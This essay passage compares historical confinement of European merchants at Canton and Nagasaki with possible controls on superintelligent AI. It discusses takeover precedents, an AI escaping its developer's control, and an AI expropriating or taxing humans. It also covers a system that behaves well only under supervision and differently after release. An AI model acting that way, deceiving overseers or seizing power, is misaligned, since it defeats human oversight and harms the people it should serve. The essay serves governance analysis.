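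Castro seems right that the leaders may disagree less in practice than their rhetoric implies. None of the three publicly supported government by AI, and all of their companies sell systems that do more and more work without help. The difficulty is that tasks and government overlap. Driving a car is a task, but deciding which patients get a scarce drug also means deciding who lives, and a hospital could give that decision to an AI as one more life-critical case. An AI that distributed a country's resources would be governing under almost any definition. Goldstein and Salib add a practical reason to avoid that last step. Much of the information needed to run an economy emerges only when people choose among goods at different prices, so even a very capable planner might lack it.

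Some critics did not accept Amodei's denial. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that readers can fairly infer support for a handover from his writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Williams also repeats Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people working on AI safety favour handing over control. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

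OpenAI then made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their limit resembles Aguirre's, but he would stop companies before they reached superintelligence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no workable middle course. His *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) argues that every alternative to a handover is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI.

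## Where the comparison between merchants and AI holds and fails

Nobody has yet tried to confine a superintelligent AI, so people debating whether it could work look for precedents. Several have turned to the age of European expansion, mostly to its conquests. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three of them to argue that an AI could take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand men, had seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. All three faced much larger forces and quarrelled with their own side. Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better technology and to experience in making and breaking alliances.

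Matthew Barnett replied that smallpox and other diseases were the main reason the Spanish succeeded in the Americas, and that Afonso took trading ports rather than civilisations. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso, and that the Aztecs and Incas would have vastly outnumbered the Spanish even after losing nine-tenths of their people. Another reader quoted a military historian who judged indigenous American armies to be thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in weapons and tactics, which would mean the gap in technology was large. Kokotajlo later read three long histories of the conquests and stood by his argument.

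These objections leave out the hosts who kept Europeans confined. Kokotajlo denied that he had chosen only successful conquests, arguing in part that there were no other Indian Oceans for the Portuguese to fail to conquer. But the Portuguese embassy of 1517 failed on the South China coast, and the Portuguese eventually settled at Macau as tenants. Kokotajlo claimed only that a small force can occasionally take over a large region, which is still consistent with this history. However, a list of conquests cannot show how likely a takeover is, because it omits the hosts in China and Japan who restricted some of the same Europeans to trade for generations.

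Other writers compare AI systems, or the businesses that make them, to the English East India Company. The 2026 essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* notes that the Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India, and calls this a natural template for AI systems that people bring in to manage logistics, trade or finance. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises Allison Stanger's argument that technology firms are repeating the Company's colonisation of India at a faster pace. The comparison with firms is easier to defend, since businesses plainly have interests of their own. Both accounts leave out the Company's conduct at Canton, where it paid its duties and its captains pressed for peace in 1808.

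Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering rather than with merchants, and concludes that no single model fits. Controls like those on nuclear weapons might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can watch, while AI that poses little risk could be governed much as the internet is. These technologies are a good guide to controlling equipment but a poorer one to controlling AI agents, which can negotiate and look for ways round the rules, as merchants did.

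Vermeer ends with a warning from Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". Maas has also collected cases in which governments or scientists held back from a promising technology. For example, states started or considered more than thirty nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because abandoned projects leave little trace. But he concedes that AI lacks some of the features that made restraint easier, such as a long wait before anyone could make a profit. His cases show that competition does not always force a technology into use, but this does not establish that governments could hold back AI.

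One of his examples also shows how easily a precedent can mislead. He credits the Tokugawa shogunate with a 250-year ban on firearms, but cannon guarded Nagasaki harbour when HMS *Phaeton* arrived in 1808. The cannon were about a century old, which looks more like neglect during a long peace than a ban.

The parallels that follow between the enclaves' controls and possible controls on AI are inferences from the events. They do not come from any of these writers or from the historians of Canton, Nagasaki and Macau, and they deserve at least as much suspicion.

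### Stopping the trade

Officials at Canton stopped British trade in 1808 and 1834, and both times the British backed down. A government could likewise cut the power to a data centre or order a company to suspend an AI system. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, lists comparable penalties, including fines, limits on electricity and computing power, and loss of internet access.

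A threat to cut off trade works only if the target minds losing it. An AI company does, because it needs customers. Nobody knows whether an AI system would mind in the same way, so for now the threat works mainly on the people who develop and sell it.

The host also has to be able to bear the loss. Japan could do without the Dutch, but Nagasaki suffered badly in years when their ship failed to arrive. Dependence on AI may be similarly uneven within a society. A hospital that still employs people who can read scans could switch off its AI for a month, while a software company whose engineers no longer understood their own code might not last a week. Turning a system off for a few days and seeing what stopped working would test dependence better than measuring how much the system is used. Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes, for example, does not show how long the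 company could manage without Claude. If governments never run such tests, they may find out how dependent they are only when they need to carry out a threat to switch AI off.

### Making someone answer for the agent

At Canton, a ship could not trade until a hong merchant had agreed to take responsibility for it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a law that made a named company pay for any harm an AI agent caused. The Pro-Human AI Declaration objects to using AI as a "liability shield", which suggests support for this kind of law.

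The liability rule might work better for AI than it did for merchants. Officials imprisoned the hong merchant Yan Qixiang after English women came to the factories, although he had no real power to keep them out. A company can limit what its AI agents can do, monitor them and withdraw them, and the developer can retrain the system, so liability would fall on people with some ability to prevent the harm.

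It is less obvious who should pay for harm caused by an AI agent, because one company may train the model, another may build the agent from it, and a customer may set it to work. Each could blame the others. The Canton system avoided much of this argument by settling who was responsible before any goods changed hands. A government could likewise bar an agent from making payments until somebody had accepted responsibility for it.

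That person would also need enough money to cover the losses. The Hingtae house failed with debts far greater than its owners could pay, and a small firm running thousands of AI agents could cause losses just as far beyond its means. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer would have to charge risky firms more, which the Consoo Fund did not do.

Severe penalties can also encourage people to hide what went wrong, as when magistrates reported killings at Macau as accidents. If one report of a misbehaving agent could ruin a company, the company would have a similar reason to call the misbehavior a software fault.

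### Controlling a single gate

China could search ships at the Bocca Tigris and starve Macau by closing the Border Gate. Governments have no comparable checkpoint for a finished AI model once its developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone with suitable computers can then copy and run it. A government can still order the developer to stop supplying the model, but this will not remove the copies already made.

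Vermeer warns governments, with good reason, not to rely heavily on controlling who receives software or model weights. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on things inspectors could find, such as fissile material and missiles. Encryption, however, was mostly knowledge and software, and the US government tried and failed to restrict open-source programs such as OpenPGP. Free-speech law further weakened its position.

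Computer chips are a better candidate for a point of control like the Border Gate, and by 2023 the United States was restricting exports of those needed to train the most advanced models. But a few companies also control much of the chip supply, whereas Qing officials did not need a private company's cooperation to close the Border Gate. DT Next's *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled* reports that the chip maker Nvidia, with some 42,000 employees, is worth more than $5 trillion, about as much as Germany produces in a year.

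Controlling chips would work best against developers who need enormous numbers of them. If people could build dangerous models with ordinary computers, Vermeer thinks effective control of the hardware might become impossible. Something similar happened at Canton when the opium ships moved to Lintin. Officials still controlled the legal trade upriver, but the most valuable British import came ashore elsewhere.

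Controlling access through a single gate is harder when there are many AI companies, but rivalry between them could help expose violations. The Portuguese at Macau drove away the Spanish at Pinhal to protect their own trade, and an AI company that obeyed the rules would have a similar motive to report a competitor that broke them.

### Officials who live off the trade

MLIT explains that Nagasaki's merchants still needed foreign trade after the shogunate expelled the Portuguese from Dejima, so they lobbied to have the Dutch moved to the island. The shogunate agreed, so people who lived off the trade helped set up the most famous of the enclaves.

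Governments may come to depend on AI for taxes, investment and work in their own offices, much as Canton's officials depended on foreign trade for duties. This dependence can support controls. Those officials wanted foreigners to stay in the port where they could tax them, and a government that taxes AI companies has a reason to make them register and keep accounts. But the customs superintendents, or Hoppos, also ignored illegal loans to hong merchants because enforcing the ban might have reduced the duties they owed Beijing. A finance ministry could likewise object to suspending a profitable AI system because it might lose tax revenue. The risk of weak enforcement seems greatest when one office collects the money and decides whether to enforce the rules.

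Some critics want to break up the largest technology companies. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* reports the historian William Dalrymple's view that the instruments for doing so "still exist". Breaking up the companies might weaken their influence over governments, but Canton's history suggests that it would not necessarily make AI easier to confine. After Parliament ended the English Company's monopoly in 1834, officials there had to deal with many private traders, some of whom wanted a war.

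### Differences that make confinement easier or harder

Britain broke the Canton system with power it had built up in its own shipyards and in India, where no Qing official could inspect it. AI companies build most of their power in offices and data centres subject to the laws of the countries trying to control it. Governments can count the chips, question the staff and read the accounts, which makes confinement easier than it was for the Qing. But they are also more tempted not to use these controls. They and their citizens pay for AI's growth, whereas the shogunate never financed Dutch warships. Investors and customers fund each new model because they want what it can do, and a government that slowed its own companies would worry about falling behind other countries.

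AI agents are much harder to confine than merchants because they can be copied and can act quickly. Dejima had only a handful of Dutch residents. Letters between Nagasaki and Edo took weeks, but the Dutch were no faster, so officials could keep up. A company can start thousands of copies of an AI agent in a day, and they may trade too quickly for anyone to follow. However, the copies start out alike, so engineers can test one in thousands of invented situations and learn something about the rest. No magistrate could test a Dutch chief this way before he landed. But if the tests miss a fault, every copy will have it.

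Japanese officials also had a fair idea of what the Dutch wanted and knew whom to hold responsible for them. The Company handed over Pieter Nuijts in 1632 because it wanted to keep trading. An AI system might have aims that its own developer did not know about, and if it escaped the developer's control, officials would have no equivalent of the governor-general at Batavia to complain to. This makes confinement harder, although an AI with no home government would also have no navy to defend it.

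Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* summarises a discussion in which Yuval Noah Harari compared AIs to immigrants who enter a country virtually and may need legal recognition there. If those AIs were made abroad, a foreign company and perhaps its government would back them, and that government could demand access to the market as Britain did at Canton. A country that imported most of its AI would be closer to the Qing's position than one that made its own.

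The most hopeful difference is that developers can try to shape an AI system's goals, which no host could do with the Dutch. If training worked reliably, confinement would be far easier, and perhaps unnecessary in many cases. Thompson summarises two ways training can fail. A developer may specify the wrong goal, or the system may learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training and different behaviour after release. Developers could not reliably detect the second problem when Thompson wrote in late 2025.

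Confinement can make that problem harder to notice. Jacques Specx thought Japanese soldiers were lambs at home, where justice was strict, and devils abroad. Whether or not he was right, an AI that behaves well under close supervision may likewise be doing so because it is supervised. Its record would be good evidence that the controls were working, but it wouldn't do much to show that anyone could safely remove them.

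### Whether a stronger AI would still trade

Merchants at Canton kept most of the rules partly because they gained from doing so. Some people hope that gains from trade would also restrain an AI much stronger than its hosts. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) responds to the common objection that humans don't trade with ants by arguing that the obstacle is communication. Ants could clean pipes, chase away pests and find leaks inside walls, and Grace estimates that a colony could sweep a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. But people can't tell ants what they want or promise them food in return. AI systems can communicate with people, so this particular obstacle to trade would not arise.

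Communication may not be enough, however. People can communicate with dogs and horses to some extent, but they own and breed them instead of bargaining with them. Grace also suggests that people might be worse off than ants in one way, because ants can do many things that humans cannot, whereas AI may eventually do everything that humans can. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, so people might remain useful in some jobs for a while.

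Thompson makes a more ambitious economic case, using a model in which an AI cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they own. Thompson then makes the people's position worse in stages.

| Situation | What the AI does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing theft costs people less than putting up with it |
| People can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes only part of the zinc | The AI is patient enough |
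| One AI rules and nobody can leave | Taxes people | The AI is patient enough |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance for zinc not yet mined | The AI is patient enough; otherwise it ignores people |

The third case resembles a king who keeps taxes bearable so that his subjects will go on working. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it seizes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year once people have lost their reason to produce, and *T* what a tax brings in every year. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on next year's income compared with this year's. The AI does better by taxing if

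*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose that seizing everything brings an AI 100 units in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while a tax brings in 40 a year. The AI will choose the tax if *δ*, the value it places on a unit next year relative to a unit this year, is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because a digital system has no natural lifespan.

But the result depends on people being hard to replace. If the AI could seize the mines and run them with its own machines, it might get 50 units a year afterwards instead of 10. Seizure would then yield more than the tax in every year, so even a very patient AI would gain from it. Thompson answers that the AI would have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc, and would leave that work to people. This is plausible while computing power is scarce, but less so if the AI can build another machine with fewer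 resources than the food, land and energy a worker needs.

The Dutch Company behaved in both ways. It taxed Chinese settlers on Taiwan, much as Thompson predicts, but it wiped out the Banda Islanders and brought in slaves. The Company wanted a lasting monopoly on Banda, so impatience doesn't explain what it did there. It didn't need the islanders because slaves could do their work.

Trade can also help the stronger party learn to do without its partner. The tea plants that Siebold smuggled out of Japan helped the Dutch grow tea where Japanese officials could not limit the harvest. Similarly, AI systems learn to do people's work largely from what people have written and made.
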